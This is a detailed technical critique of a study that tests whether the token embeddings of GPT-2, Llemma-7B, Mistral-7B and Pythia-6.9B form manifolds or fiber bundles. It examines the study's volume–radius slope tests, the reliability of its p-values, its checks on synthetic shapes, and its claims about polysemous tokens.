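The manifold test and the fiber bundle test start from the same list of distances but allow different slopes. Robinson and colleagues combine them in one procedure, Algorithm 1, which examines each token separately and returns a p-value for each hypothesis. The only part of the model it uses is the embedding matrix, so a token's spelling and meaning don't directly affect whether the tests flag it.

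### From distances to slopes

The algorithm first computes the distance between every pair of tokens, about 1.26 billion pairs in GPT-2. It then sorts each token's distances from smallest to largest. The token's volume–radius curve plots $\log v$ against $\log r_v$, where $r_v$ is the distance to the $v$-th nearest neighbour.

The algorithm keeps the ranks from $v_{\min}$ to $v_{\max}$ and ignores the rest. The 2024 study fitted one straight line to a band of this kind. Algorithm 1 instead estimates a slope at every rank, using the neighbours on either side:

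$$s_v=\frac{\log(v+1)-\log(v-1)}{\log r_{v+1}-\log r_{v-1}}.$$

This is a three-point centred difference. If the curve is perfectly straight, every $s_v$ is close to the local dimension.

Estimates of local dimension from real distances scatter widely, with larger errors upward than downward. Suppose a token has local dimension 53 and its hundredth neighbour lies at a distance of 3.8. The distances to its 99th and 101st neighbours should then differ by about 0.0014. If the difference is 0.001 smaller, the estimate jumps from 53 to about 175. If it is 0.001 larger, the estimate falls only to about 31.

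When two distances are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no finite slope. This matters for Llemma-7B because the 2024 study found ties among nearest neighbours in its embeddings. In an early version of the 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues reported a dimension of more than a million for Llemma at small radii. This can't be a geometric dimension, because the embeddings have only 4,096 coordinates, but near-ties would produce a figure like that.

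### Comparing neighbouring windows

To find a change in slope, the algorithm compares the averages of two adjacent windows of $W$ slope estimates each, then slides both windows along the curve and repeats the comparison. A knee should show up most clearly when it falls between the windows, because one average then covers the slopes before the knee and the other covers the slopes after it.

The comparison is a two-sample t-test, a standard way to judge whether two sets of numbers have different means. It divides the difference between the averages by an estimate of its random error,

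$$t=\frac{\bar s_2-\bar s_1}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/W}},$$

where $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ are the average slopes at smaller and larger radii, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations within the windows. For example, let each window hold 25 estimates with a standard deviation of 10, and let the averages be 50 and 60. Then $t$ is about 3.5, and the usual tables give a p-value of about 0.0009 for a difference at least this large in either direction.

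That p-value assumes that the estimates are independent and roughly normal, which is doubtful here because neighbouring slopes share distances. It is also not corrected for the other comparisons. If 150 pairs of windows fit on the curve, correcting for all of them would mean that the smallest p-value had to be below 0.0000067 to pass at the 0.001 level.

The algorithm records two p-values, one for the manifold hypothesis that the slope is constant and one for the fiber-bundle hypothesis that the slope does not increase. A drop in slope from 60 to 50 can therefore count against a manifold but not against a fiber bundle. The algorithm then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction and flags a token if its p-value is below 0.001.

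The fiber bundle test appears to use the manifold test's p-value and add the condition that the slope must rise. Across the four models, all 23 tokens listed as failing the fiber bundle test also fail the manifold test. For 22 of them, the p-value listed for the fiber bundle test is the manifold test's p-value rounded up to a single digit. If the fiber bundle test were a separate one-sided t-test, its p-value would normally be half the two-sided value.

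The algorithm compares different parts of one token's curve, not the curves of neighbouring tokens, and neither test uses the size of the slope. A token with a slope of 500 throughout the chosen range passes, and so does a token with a slope of 5, even if the two are close together. The algorithm can therefore miss a change of dimension that would be obvious on a map of local dimensions.

### Choosing the ranges

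The user has to choose $W$, $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$. Neither the printed algorithm nor the conference poster gives the values used for the four models. Anyone repeating the analysis would have to look for them in the public code repository, stratified_estimator, or choose new ones.

A larger $W$ averages out more of the scatter but blurs changes that lie close together. Two knees inside one window may partly cancel, for instance when the slope rises and soon falls again. A smaller $W$ can separate such knees but is less likely to detect either.

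Robinson and colleagues chose two ranges of radii for each model by inspecting the curves of a sample of tokens. They intended the ranges to match the two cases of Theorem 1 and tested each range separately for a rising slope. Together with the manifold test, this makes three tests per token.

The same ranges are used for a model's whole vocabulary, so ranges that suit the sampled tokens may suit others badly. For an isolated token, the same ranks correspond to much larger radii than for a token in a crowded region. The sampled tokens are also part of the vocabulary being tested, so if someone picks a range because the curves bend there, the bends will look more surprising than they should. This problem is less serious when the range is chosen from a small sample than when it is adjusted for every token, but a rule that does not depend on the curves would have been safer.

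The ranges also determine which spaces a rejection can rule out. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues state the hypotheses for balls whose radius is smaller than the reach $\tau$ of the token subspace. The null hypothesis therefore assumes a reach greater than $r_{v_{\max}}$, the distance to the last neighbour used. If a test uses neighbours out to a distance of 4.0, a rejection is evidence against manifolds with reach above 4.0, but little evidence against manifolds that bend more tightly. Raising $v_{\max}$ gives the test more data, but a rejection then rules out fewer spaces.

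### What changed between versions

In the early version of their paper, Robinson and colleagues called the two ranges "fiber" and "base" and reported a dimension for each. They later renamed the ranges "smaller radius" and "larger radius". The later names are better because they describe what the algorithm measures without assuming that a fiber and a base exist. The renaming did not affect the fiber bundle results; both versions list the same 23 tokens with the same p-values.

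The reported dimensions changed more. The early version gives one number per range for each model. On the poster, Robinson and colleagues instead give quartiles, and only for tokens where the test does not reject the manifold hypothesis. Excluding the other tokens is reasonable, since a token whose slope changes has no single local dimension, but those are the tokens the paper is about. The quartiles are also not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, which cover nearly the whole vocabulary.

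The early version contains one theorem, on volumes in fiber bundles, and proposes future experiments on how flagged tokens affect responses. A later version adds a second theorem, about whether singularities persist into a model's output.

### Computing cost

Robinson and colleagues ran the procedure on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-3820 processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. Each model took about 12 hours, almost all of it spent computing the distances. The remaining steps, including all three tests, took a few minutes.

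They stored the full table of distances, which has about 2.5 billion entries for GPT-2. At eight bytes per entry, the table takes up about 20 gigabytes and just fits in the memory of such a machine. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would require four times as much memory.

The distances do not depend on $W$, $v_{\min}$ or $v_{\max}$, so one can save the table and repeat the tests in minutes with longer windows or shifted ranges to see which tokens remain flagged. A token flagged under most reasonable settings would be much better evidence of an irregularity than one flagged under a single setting.

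### Three tokens from GPT-2

The tokens "#", "¢" and "$", all single symbols, illustrate what the algorithm tests for. Their curves cover similar radii, from about 3.6 to 4.0.

The curve for "#" is close to a straight line with a slope of about 53. Increasing the radius by 1 per cent therefore multiplies the number of neighbours by about 1.7, and increasing it by 9 per cent takes the number from 10 to 1,000. Adjacent windows have similar average slopes wherever they are placed, so the algorithm finds no change.

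The curve for "¢" changes slope near a radius of 3.9. When the boundary between the two windows reaches that radius, the averages differ and the p-value falls. The curve for "$" changes slope twice, near 3.8 and near 4.0, so a line fitted to the whole curve would not describe any part of it well.

None of the three tokens passes the 0.001 threshold, and none appears in the list of GPT-2 tokens for which the test rejects the manifold hypothesis. The poster is misleading here, because Robinson and colleagues label parts of the same plot as rejections of the manifold hypothesis, and one part as a rejection of the fiber bundle hypothesis at large radius. The last label presumably refers to the change near 4.0 in the curve for "$". The labels illustrate the kind of bend that leads to a rejection when the evidence is strong enough, but the evidence for these tokens is too weak.

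### Checks on shapes with known singularities

Robinson and colleagues also ran the tests on points sampled from three artificial shapes, where they knew in advance which points were singular.

The tests correctly rejected nothing on the first shape, a sphere. But a sphere is an easy case, because measuring in straight lines cancels the effect of its curvature, so the slope is exactly 2 until the ball contains the whole sphere. Only chance variation in the sample could have caused a rejection, so the result does not show how the tests treat a smooth surface whose slope changes with the ball's radius. A doughnut-shaped surface would have been a harder check, because its curvature varies and opposite sides of the tube face each other.

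For the second check, they sampled 1,200 points from a surface with a cusp. The manifold test found the cusp with a p-value below $5\times10^{-8}$ but missed the surface's boundary. The printed equation of the surface is

$$z^8+x^2+y^2=0,$$

which must be a mistake. None of the three terms can be negative, so the only real solution is the single point $x=y=z=0$.

The intended equation was probably $z^8=x^2+y^2$. The cross-section of this surface at height $z$ is a circle of radius $z^4$, so the surface narrows to a sharp tip. Its area within a small distance $r$ of the tip is about $2\pi r^5/5$ on each side, which gives a slope of 5 although the surface is two-dimensional. The slope stays near 5 while the surface is narrow, then falls towards 2 as it widens. If this is the right surface, the manifold test can detect the tip only through that fall, because it would accept a constant slope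 of 5. The fiber bundle test would not detect the fall.

The horn also has very little area near its tip. If the horn is cut off at height 1 and the points are evenly spread, only about 14 of the 1,200 would lie below height 0.5, so most of the neighbours used to test the tip would be some way up the horn.

Missing the boundary matters less because an edge is not a singularity. For a point exactly on a straight edge, the ball contains half a disc at every radius, so the slope is always 2. For a point near the edge, the slope dips, but by less than twice the standard error of an estimate from 100 neighbours.

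The third shape was a "lollipop" with two singularities, sampled at 3,000 points. The manifold test located both, flagging 75 points near one and 58 near the other. It flagged more than two points because regular points near a singularity can have knees too. For the same reason, the number of flagged tokens in a language model is not a count of singularities, since many of them could be regular points near the same irregularity.

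The fiber bundle test flagged only 2 of the 3,000 points, which is disappointing because the slope should rise when a ball centred on the stick reaches the head. The test may therefore miss most violations even when the dimensions are small, so a model's token embeddings could be far from a fiber bundle even if the test flags few or no tokens.

All three shapes fit in ordinary space, which limits what we can infer from them about GPT-2. Where a line meets a surface, the dimension doubles from 1 to 2. If a region of dimension 498 met one of dimension 499, the slope would change by only 0.2 per cent. Even under ideal conditions, estimating a slope near 498 with a standard error of 1 would require about 248,000 neighbours, nearly five times as many as GPT-2 has tokens. The tests could detect only much larger changes at such dimensions.

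The checks also leave the rate of false rejections at these dimensions unknown. To measure it, one could draw 50,257 points at random from a smooth shape with several hundred dimensions, run Algorithm 1 with the settings used for GPT-2, and count the points it flags, all of which would be false rejections. A single run should take about as long as the GPT-2 test, and repeating it would show how often the algorithm flags any points in a sample from a smooth shape.

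## Results in GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia

Robinson and colleagues ran their three tests on every token in four vocabularies, and about one token in 840 failed the manifold test:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold test rejections | Smallest p-value | Fiber bundle rejections, smaller radii | Fiber bundle rejections, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 12 | 7 |
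| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |

The manifold test rejects 195 times in 164,543 tokens, a rate of 0.12 per cent. This is close to the false rejection rate expected at the 0.001 level without correction for multiple testing.

Robinson and colleagues write in the abstract of the conference paper that their null hypothesis, a fiber bundle, "is frequently rejected". The fiber bundle test rejects 23 times, or once in about 7,150 tokens. GPT-2 accounts for 19 of these rejections and Pythia for none. At the other 172 places where the manifold test rejects, the slope presumably fell. The slope also falls in the middle of a strip of paper, so about 88 per cent of the manifold test's rejections are compatible with a smooth shape that has edges.

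### Dimensions at smaller and larger radii

The procedure also estimates a dimension for each token in two ranges of radii. In this table, a quarter of a model's tokens lie at or below the first number in each cell, half at or below the second and three quarters at or below the third:

| Model | Dimension at smaller radii | Dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
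| Llemma-7B | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

These quartiles cover all tokens. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues leave out the tokens that fail the manifold test, but this should make little difference because at most 0.14 per cent of any vocabulary fails.

Llemma's three figures at smaller radii all equal 4,096, the full length of its vectors. They are not credible as dimensions, because they would mean that the neighbours of most tokens spread out in every available direction. They more likely result from tied distances, which Robinson and colleagues found in 2024 among the nearest 100 or so neighbours. Ties make the slope infinite, and the result appears to have been capped at 4,096. When the 2024 analysis left those neighbours out, its median was close to the 11 reported here for larger radii.

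The ties may come from rounding, as they suggested, but a tight clump of nearly identical embeddings would also produce them, because all its members are almost equally far from any token outside it. One candidate in their 2024 maps is a very small, low-dimensional region of non-printing Unicode characters, which appears in both Llemma and Mistral. Either way, we can conclude little from the lack of fiber bundle rejections at smaller radii in Llemma, since the test had hardly any usable slopes to work with. Ties may also have inflated Mistral's median of 48.

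In the 2024 study, GPT-2's median dimension was far above those of Llemma and Mistral, but its fits also started at much nearer neighbours. In the new figures, the four medians at larger radii are 14, 11, 6 and 5, so much of the earlier contrast probably came from the choice of neighbours.

The quartiles are harder to reconcile with the rejection counts. Half of GPT-2's tokens have a slope of at least 389 at smaller radii, and three quarters have a slope of at most 32 at larger radii, so at least a quarter of the vocabulary, about 12,500 tokens, must meet both conditions. Their slopes fall at least twelvefold, which is the kind of change the manifold test should detect, yet it rejects only 68 times. Perhaps the sliding windows never straddle the fall, or single slope estimates vary so much that even a drop this large doesn't stand out. In either case, the 68 rejections are a poor estimate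 of how many tokens have a changing slope.

### One space or several pieces

Robinson and colleagues present two kinds of evidence against a manifold. The dimension varies widely across each vocabulary, and their tests reject the manifold hypothesis at individual tokens. The strength of each kind of evidence depends on whether the token subspace is connected.

A connected manifold has the same dimension at every point. If GPT-2's token subspace is connected, and its dimension really is about 16 around numbers and nearly 500 around most other tokens, then it cannot be a manifold. This conclusion doesn't depend on rejecting the manifold hypothesis at any particular token, but it doesn't show where the dimension changes.

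If the vocabulary consists of separate pieces, each piece can be smooth and have its own dimension, like a sheet of paper beside a thread, so a spread of dimensions is not evidence of a singularity. GPT-2's dimensions look like a mixture, with at least three peaks in their histogram. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues label one peak as numbers, months, weekdays and cardinal directions, another as single English words, and the third as mostly word fragments. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found that tokens of low dimension often belong to clusters of related meaning.

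Robinson and colleagues conclude from the varying dimension that none of the four token subspaces is a manifold. But they also infer that the space is disconnected, because most of the models contain tokens of dimension zero, and this seems to weaken the first argument considerably. In their 2024 study, they tried to address the problem by showing that dimension varies within single blobs of a t-SNE map. They admitted that t-SNE could merge separate pieces into one blob, but thought this unlikely. In any case, a vocabulary is a finite set of points, so it can be called connected only relative to a stated scale, such as a distance below which we link tokens.

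Rejections at single tokens depend less on this question, because they concern only a token's surroundings. If the space is connected, a sound rejection means that it is singular or bends sharply somewhere within the radii tested, or nearly touches itself. If the space has several pieces, a rejection may mean only that the growing ball has reached another piece, and both pieces may be smooth. A second piece that close still violates the null hypothesis, because two pieces separated by a gap have a joint reach of at most half the gap.

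None of the 68 entries on GPT-2's list of flagged tokens contains a digit. The test might be expected to flag tokens where numeric tokens meet the rest of the vocabulary, because the difference in dimension is greatest there. But the lack of digits is only weak evidence against a joint between the two groups, since the list would include only about two of the 1,694 numeric tokens if the test flagged them at the average rate. Pythia's list does include "1990", "198" and "120".

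### Which tokens fail

The lowest p-values in GPT-2 belong to "Xan", "chemist", "fry" and "laughable". Llemma's list starts with "clojure" (a programming language), Mistral's with "CV" and "ember", and Pythia's with "psychotic". "Xan" and "laughable" also fail the fiber bundle test, while the others fail only the manifold test.

GPT-2's list contains "laughable" and "Thankfully" twice each, with different p-values. For each word, the test probably rejected at two places on the curve of one token, in which case GPT-2's 68 rejections come from 66 tokens. The repeated entries are probably not separate tokens for the word with and without a preceding space, because both entries for "laughable" are marked "Must start a word" and neither entry for "Thankfully" is.

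Robinson and colleagues say the flagged GPT-2 tokens can appear only at the beginning of words, but in their own list they mark only 45 of the 68 that way. The unmarked tokens include fragments such as "uddled" and "otally", which are very unlikely to begin a word. They mark 23 of 33 tokens for Llemma, 18 of 40 for Mistral and 32 of 54 for Pythia.

In GPT-2, 66 per cent of the 68 flagged tokens start a word, but Robinson and colleagues don't report the share for the whole vocabulary. With so few flagged tokens, the result would be unremarkable if that share were anywhere between roughly 54 and 76 per cent. Anyone with the vocabulary file could compute it in a few seconds.

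Their description of Pythia's flagged tokens is even less accurate. They say nearly all are word fragments or short sequences with little meaning of their own, but about half are complete words or names, such as "Hebrew", "reasonable", "Austria", "chairman" and "radiological". For Llemma and Mistral, they write that the tokens either begin words or are word fragments. That describes most tokens in any vocabulary, yet it doesn't cover Mistral's asterisk or Llemma's "}^{-", a piece of mathematical typesetting. They also conclude that tokens which begin a word or are fragments are "often located at an irregularity". The lists can't support this, because they only show how many of the flagged tokens begin a word. The conclusion requires a large share of all word-initial tokens to be flagged, and that share must be tiny because the tests flag so few tokens of any kind.

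Robinson and colleagues illustrate an irregularity by plotting the neighborhood of "ember" in Mistral, projected from 4,096 dimensions to three. They label "ember" and "P" as likely cusps, and ":" and "ly" as pinch points. Only "ember" is on Mistral's list of 40 tokens. The other three labels are based on how the plot looks, and projection can bring distant parts of a shape together, so a pinch that appears in three dimensions may not exist in 4,096.

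### Words with several meanings

The 2025 paper suggests that singularities may arise because many words have more than one meaning (polysemy). The idea comes from *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020), which uses the example of "mole". Its vector should be close to those of "birthmark" and "counterspy", but those two shouldn't be close to each other, so no single position for "mole" meets both requirements.

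They suppose that meanings form a manifold in which each meaning has its own point. When a language uses one word for several meanings, it glues their points together. The result is a pinched manifold, which is smooth except at the glued points. Removing a word with several meanings, such as "mole", from a small region around it splits the region into separate pieces, one for each meaning. Removing a word with one meaning leaves the region around it connected, as long as the region has at least two dimensions.

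Jakubowski and colleagues turned this into a measure called topological polysemy. For a given word, they take the $n$ nearest neighbours and keep only the direction from the word to each, so the neighbours become points on a sphere. They then grow balls around these points and record the radius at which each cluster merges with another. The measure is half the sum of these radii, so it is large when the neighbours lie in scattered directions. They trained the word vectors with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, on 65 million words of text containing 127,151 different words.

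They report that the measure correlates well with the number of meanings a word has. They also tested a separate method, based on the same idea, on a public 2010 task in which a program must sort 8,915 passages by the meaning of one of 100 target words. The method did almost as well as the best system entered that year.

These results fit the pinching idea, but differences in local dimension could explain the correlation more simply. The measure rises with local dimension as well as with the number of pieces, because random directions in a high-dimensional region are far apart even if nothing is pinched. If words with many meanings tend to have higher-dimensional neighbourhoods, the same correlation would appear without any singularity.

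The 2025 tests also don't measure whether a neighbourhood splits into separate pieces, which this theory relies on. Suppose four flat sheets of dimension $d$ meet at "mole". There are then four times as many neighbours within distance $r$ as there would be on one sheet, but the number still grows as $r^d$. This raises the volume–radius curve but leaves its slope at $d$, so the manifold test would pass "mole" however many meanings it had.

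A token near the pinch could show a change in slope, because its ball reaches the other sheets only after it has grown. But for two ten-dimensional sheets that cross at right angles, the slope rises by at most about 0.6, which is less than the standard error of an estimate from 100 neighbours. Polysemy would produce a clear signal at the word itself only if the sheets had different dimensions. With one sheet of dimension 5 and another of dimension 20, the slope would climb from 5 towards 20 as the ball grew, and the fiber bundle test could detect it. But the argument about "mole" doesn't imply that different meanings have different dimensions.

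Across the models, there are 13 fiber bundle rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger radii. Llemma and Mistral each have one more rejection at larger radii, while GPT-2 has five fewer. Robinson and colleagues, however, describe the rejections as more frequent at larger radii and find support in them for the polysemy explanation.

As examples, they say that "affect", flagged in GPT-2, and "monitor", flagged in Mistral, can each be a noun or a verb. The fragment "aunder" can become "launder", which can apply to clothes or money, and "wins" can be a noun, a verb or the start of "winsome". An explanation this flexible is hard to refute, because most common English words have several uses and a fragment can nearly always be completed into such a word. "Malaysian", "Palestinian" and "Thankfully" are on the same list of fiber bundle violations, though none is an obvious homonym, and the homonyms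 "bank", "spring" and "match" are on neither of GPT-2's lists.

A fair check would match each flagged token with several unflagged ones of similar frequency and length, then compare the number of dictionary meanings in the two groups. The comparison would still be rough because there are only 23 fiber bundle violations. If half of them were polysemous, the standard error of that share would be about ten percentage points. Without a control group, the examples show only that some flagged tokens have several meanings, which would be true of almost any list of English words.

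Jakubowski and colleagues studied only vectors that ignore context, because they expected a weaker effect in models that use it. A language model's embedding table is an intermediate case. It gives each token a single vector, as fastText does, but later layers can use the surrounding text to work out which meaning applies. Training may therefore push the vector for "mole" less strongly toward a position between its meanings.

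### Llemma and Mistral compared

Comparing Llemma with Mistral can help separate the effects of language from those of training. Robinson and colleagues state that the two models have identical token sets, so a word with two meanings in one has the same two meanings in the other. If polysemy caused the irregularities, the two models' lists of flagged tokens should overlap.

Llemma's and Mistral's token lists don't appear to overlap. They have no printed tokens in common, although both include Cyrillic characters that the paper doesn't identify. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which they think leaves a "fingerprint" on each model, and they expect the two models to respond quite differently to the same prompt.

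That is possible, but two random lists would also be unlikely to overlap. With 33 and 40 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,016, the expected overlap is 0.04 tokens. Model-specific irregularities and chance therefore explain the lack of overlap equally well, and polysemy explains it badly. The totals of 33 and 40 don't distinguish the models either, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven. Across all four models, the only word on more than one list is "assumes", which is on the lists for GPT-2 and Mistral.

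Llemma and Mistral may not have identical token sets either, since Robinson and colleagues counted 44 tokens containing a numeric character in Llemma and 31 in Mistral in 2024. The vocabularies could still share most of their words, and if so, a cause rooted in language should leave some overlap.

The dimension estimates are better evidence that Llemma and Mistral differ than the lists of flagged tokens are, because the estimates summarise thousands of tokens in each model and the lists depend on a few dozen. At larger radii, the middle half of Llemma's tokens have estimated dimensions between 8 and 14, and the middle half of Mistral's between 5 and 9. In the 2024 estimates for non-numeric tokens, the middle halves of the two models don't overlap.

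One could check whether the flagged tokens reflect training by testing two copies of a model trained on the same data from different random starting values. If the copies shared many flagged tokens, the likely cause would be the data or the language. If they shared none, the flagged tokens would depend on random variation between training runs or on noise in the test, and repeating the test with a slightly different range of neighbours would help distinguish the two.

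## How far the p-values can be trusted

A p-value below 0.001 is strong evidence from a single test, but testing a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens should produce about 50 such values by chance. Robinson and colleagues say they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is meant to limit these false positives. However, their lists of flagged tokens label the column only "p-value", so the printed values could be from before or after the correction. The p-value calculation also relies on the assumptions that slope estimates along a token's curve are independent and that tokens are evenly spread, neither of which holds exactly.

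### Before or after correction

A corrected p-value is the original multiplied by roughly the number of tokens. If the printed values are corrected, a value of 0.001 on GPT-2's list was about 0.00000002 before correction. The chance of any false rejection in a vocabulary would then be at most one in a thousand, and we would have to take all 195 rejections seriously.

If the printed values are uncorrected, the totals are close to what chance would produce. In this table only the reported counts come from the paper. The other columns are calculations from the vocabulary sizes and the printed p-values, treated as uncorrected:

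| Model | Expected by chance at 0.001 | Reported | Left after correction at 0.001 | Left after correction at 0.05 | Smallest p-value times number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50 | 68 | 0 | 2 | 0.0014 |
| Llemma-7B | 32 | 33 | 1 | 3 | 0.00014 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.0077 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0.0081 |

Only Llemma's "clojure" is left at 0.001. The 0.05 level adds "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "CV" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia. Of these seven, only "Xan" is also on the list of fiber bundle violations. Even the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, would keep only 15 of the 195 at the 5 per cent level.

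The general claim about the four models needs much less evidence than the lists of flagged tokens do. Robinson and colleagues distinguish between whether the token subspace is a manifold overall and whether it is one near a given token. One sound rejection near any token is enough to show that the subspace is not a manifold overall. The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the probability that a p-value as small as the model's smallest would appear anywhere in the vocabulary by chance, and all four limits are below 0.01. So even with uncorrected values, the manifold hypothesis fails in every model at the 5 per cent level, provided the smallest p-values are accurate. We would still lose most of the flagged tokens, and with them any prediction about prompts that contain them.

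The lists contain 147 p-values between 0.0001 and 0.001, close to the 148 that accurate, uncorrected tests of 164,543 tokens would produce by chance. If the p-values were corrected, that agreement is a coincidence. The lists also contain 18 p-values below 0.00001, where chance would produce fewer than two, so chance alone doesn't explain the lists.

The direction of the slope changes is stronger evidence against pure chance. If the slope were constant, false rejections would be split about evenly between rises and falls. Only 23 of the 195 rejections are listed as rises, while an even split would give about 98, give or take 7. This comparison assumes that the fiber bundle test used the same stretches of the curves as the manifold test, but the imbalance is too large to dismiss. Something appears to make slopes fall, though it need not be a singularity.

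In the early version of their paper, Robinson and colleagues say that their results were "insensitive to the false alarm rate". This is hard to reconcile with the lists of rejections, because lowering the level from 0.001 to 0.0001 would leave only 48 of the 195 manifold rejections and 3 of the 23 fiber bundle rejections. They also wrote that the token subspace is "provably" not a fiber bundle, but softened this to "the evidence suggests" in the published abstract. The softer wording is better, but it is still unclear whether the p-values in the tables are from before or after the correction. Printing both sets of values would settle this.

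### Neighbouring slopes share distances

The t-test in Algorithm 1 treats slope estimates as independent, although consecutive estimates use overlapping ranges of distances. We can calculate the effect for tokens spread evenly in flat space of dimension $d$. The logarithm of the distance increases from the $v$-th neighbour to the next by a random amount that averages $1/(vd)$, and these increases are independent of one another. Each slope estimate uses two consecutive increases. The estimate at rank 100 uses those from 99 to 100 and from 100 to 101, while the estimate at rank 101 uses those from 100 to 101 and from 101 to 102. Because they share an increase, the two differences in log distance have a correlation of about 1/2.

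Suppose the program takes the slope of log radius against log count, so that these differences are in the numerator. In a long window, the average then has about twice the variance that the t-test assumes, and $t$ is spread too widely by a factor of $\sqrt2$. A value of 3.29, with a nominal p-value of 0.001, really corresponds to 2.33, with a p-value of about 0.02. At that rate, uncorrected tests would flag about 1,000 GPT-2 tokens by chance. The list has 68 entries, so the program can't be both computing slopes this way and using uncorrected p-values.

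False rejections are less of a problem with corrected p-values. The same calculation gives about 13 across the four vocabularies, which is far more than the intended 0.004 but still a small part of the 195 rejections. Holm–Bonferroni allows for dependence between tokens, which matters because nearby tokens share many neighbours, but it can't fix p-values that were wrong before the correction.

The formula printed in Algorithm 1 is the other way round, with the distances in the denominator. Under the same ideal conditions, its estimate at any rank equals $2d/G$, where $G$ is the sum of two independent exponential random variables, each with mean 1. This estimate has mean $2d$ and infinite variance, so averaging these slopes would give about twice the true dimension. The median is closer to the true dimension, at about $1.19d$.

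This bias does not affect the comparison between windows, because it is the same on both sides, but the infinite variance does. Occasionally two successive increases are both tiny, and a single estimate becomes far larger than the rest. It raises both the average and the standard deviation of its window, and if it dominates both, $t$ comes out near 1 however extreme the estimate is. The test can then miss a real change of slope in the same windows. This may be why the manifold test rejects for only 68 entries in GPT-2, although the slopes of thousands of tokens appear to fall at least twelvefold.

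With the printed formula, shared distances raise the rate of false rejections and extreme estimates lower it. The actual rate could be above or below 0.001, and we can't determine which from standard t-tables. The figure of 1,000 false rejections therefore doesn't rule out uncorrected p-values.

If the algorithm keeps the smallest p-value from several positions of the sliding windows along the curve, each position is another chance of a false rejection. Three independent positions per token would raise the expected number of false rejections in GPT-2 from 50 to about 150, even with an accurate t-test. That is some evidence for corrected values, unless the extreme estimates cancel the increase.

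### Counting tokens is not measuring volume

Suppose tokens lie along a straight line, evenly spaced out to a distance of 1 on both sides of a chosen token and five times as dense beyond that. The number of tokens within distance $r$ is then proportional to $2r$ up to $r=1$ and to $10r-8$ afterwards. The log-log slope jumps from 1 to 5 at $r=1$, then falls to about 1.67 at $r=2$ and back towards 1. With enough tokens, this example would fail both the manifold test and the fiber bundle test, even though a straight line has no curvature, no edge and infinite reach.

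The same thing happens in any dimension. If $f(r)$ is the average density of tokens at distance $r$ in flat space and $\bar f(r)$ is their average density inside the ball of that radius, the slope is

$$d\,\frac{f(r)}{\bar f(r)}.$$

Doubling the density at the edge of the ball therefore doubles the slope, just as doubling the dimension might, but the effect of a jump in density fades as the ball takes in more tokens. If the density doubles when the ball holds 100 tokens and then stays constant, the slope is 50 per cent too high at 200 tokens and 25 per cent too high at 400. A rise in slope that lasts until the ball holds many times more tokens than when the rise began is harder to attribute to a single jump in density, though density that keeps increasing could still produce it.

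Robinson and colleagues stated in 2024 the assumption that counting works if tokens are "approximately uniformly distributed" on the token subspace. In the early version of the 2025 paper, they describe the tokens more generally, as a random sample from some probability distribution, and use the counts to estimate that distribution near a token. Theorem 1 also allows volume to be weighted unevenly across the space. But its two upper limits on growth don't prevent a dense region from bending the curve, so uneven density can still affect the tests.

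Very small balls would avoid the problem, because any smooth density is nearly constant in a small enough neighbourhood, and the slope there approaches $d$. But the vocabulary is fixed, and GPT-2's tokens aren't close enough together for this to work. Even a token's nearest neighbours are almost as far from it as the other tokens are.

A Gaussian (normally distributed) cloud of points shows how large the effect can be. *Mapping the semantic void*, a forum post about the embedding spaces of GPT models, sampled 10 million pairs of token embeddings and found that their distances fell in a narrow range. Commenters pointed out that this is typical in high dimensions, because the distances from any fixed point to a set of Gaussian vectors fall in a narrow band. A Gaussian cloud fills flat space, so it is a manifold with infinite reach, but it is densest in the middle.

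The slope can fall with radius even when there is no edge or singularity. For example, if 50,257 points are drawn from a Gaussian cloud that is equally wide in all 768 directions, the calculated slope around a typical point is about 160 when the ball holds 10 neighbours, 105 at 1,000 and 60 at 10,000, all far below 768. The fall is gradual, so a comparison of adjacent windows might not detect it, but it goes in the same direction as most of the reported rejections. GPT-2 is certainly not this simple, since its median slope falls much further.

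Real embeddings are likely to be unevenly spread. Lee and colleagues, for example, found clusters among tokens of low local dimension that were often missing among tokens of high local dimension. A token inside a tight cluster has many close neighbours and relatively few just outside the cluster, so its slope falls as the ball grows past the cluster. For a token just outside the cluster, the slope rises when the ball reaches it. The first token would fail the manifold test and the second would fail both tests, even without a singularity.

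How often a token appears in the training text probably matters too. Llemma, Mistral and Pythia have separate tables for input and output, so apart from weight decay, training changes a row of the input table only when its token appears in the text. Rare tokens therefore move less from their starting values. GPT-2 uses one table for both, so every training step also adjusts the tokens that did not appear, and rare tokens get most of their adjustments that way. In both designs, frequency should influence how closely tokens are packed. Robinson and colleagues suggest in their early version that the boundaries they see in Llemma and Mistral may reflect how well the training data covered the tokens concerned. If so, the boundaries could be changes in density rather than in the shape of the space. Comparing the training frequencies of flagged tokens and their neighbours with those of other tokens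 would be an easy first check.

### Radius, reach and the number of neighbours

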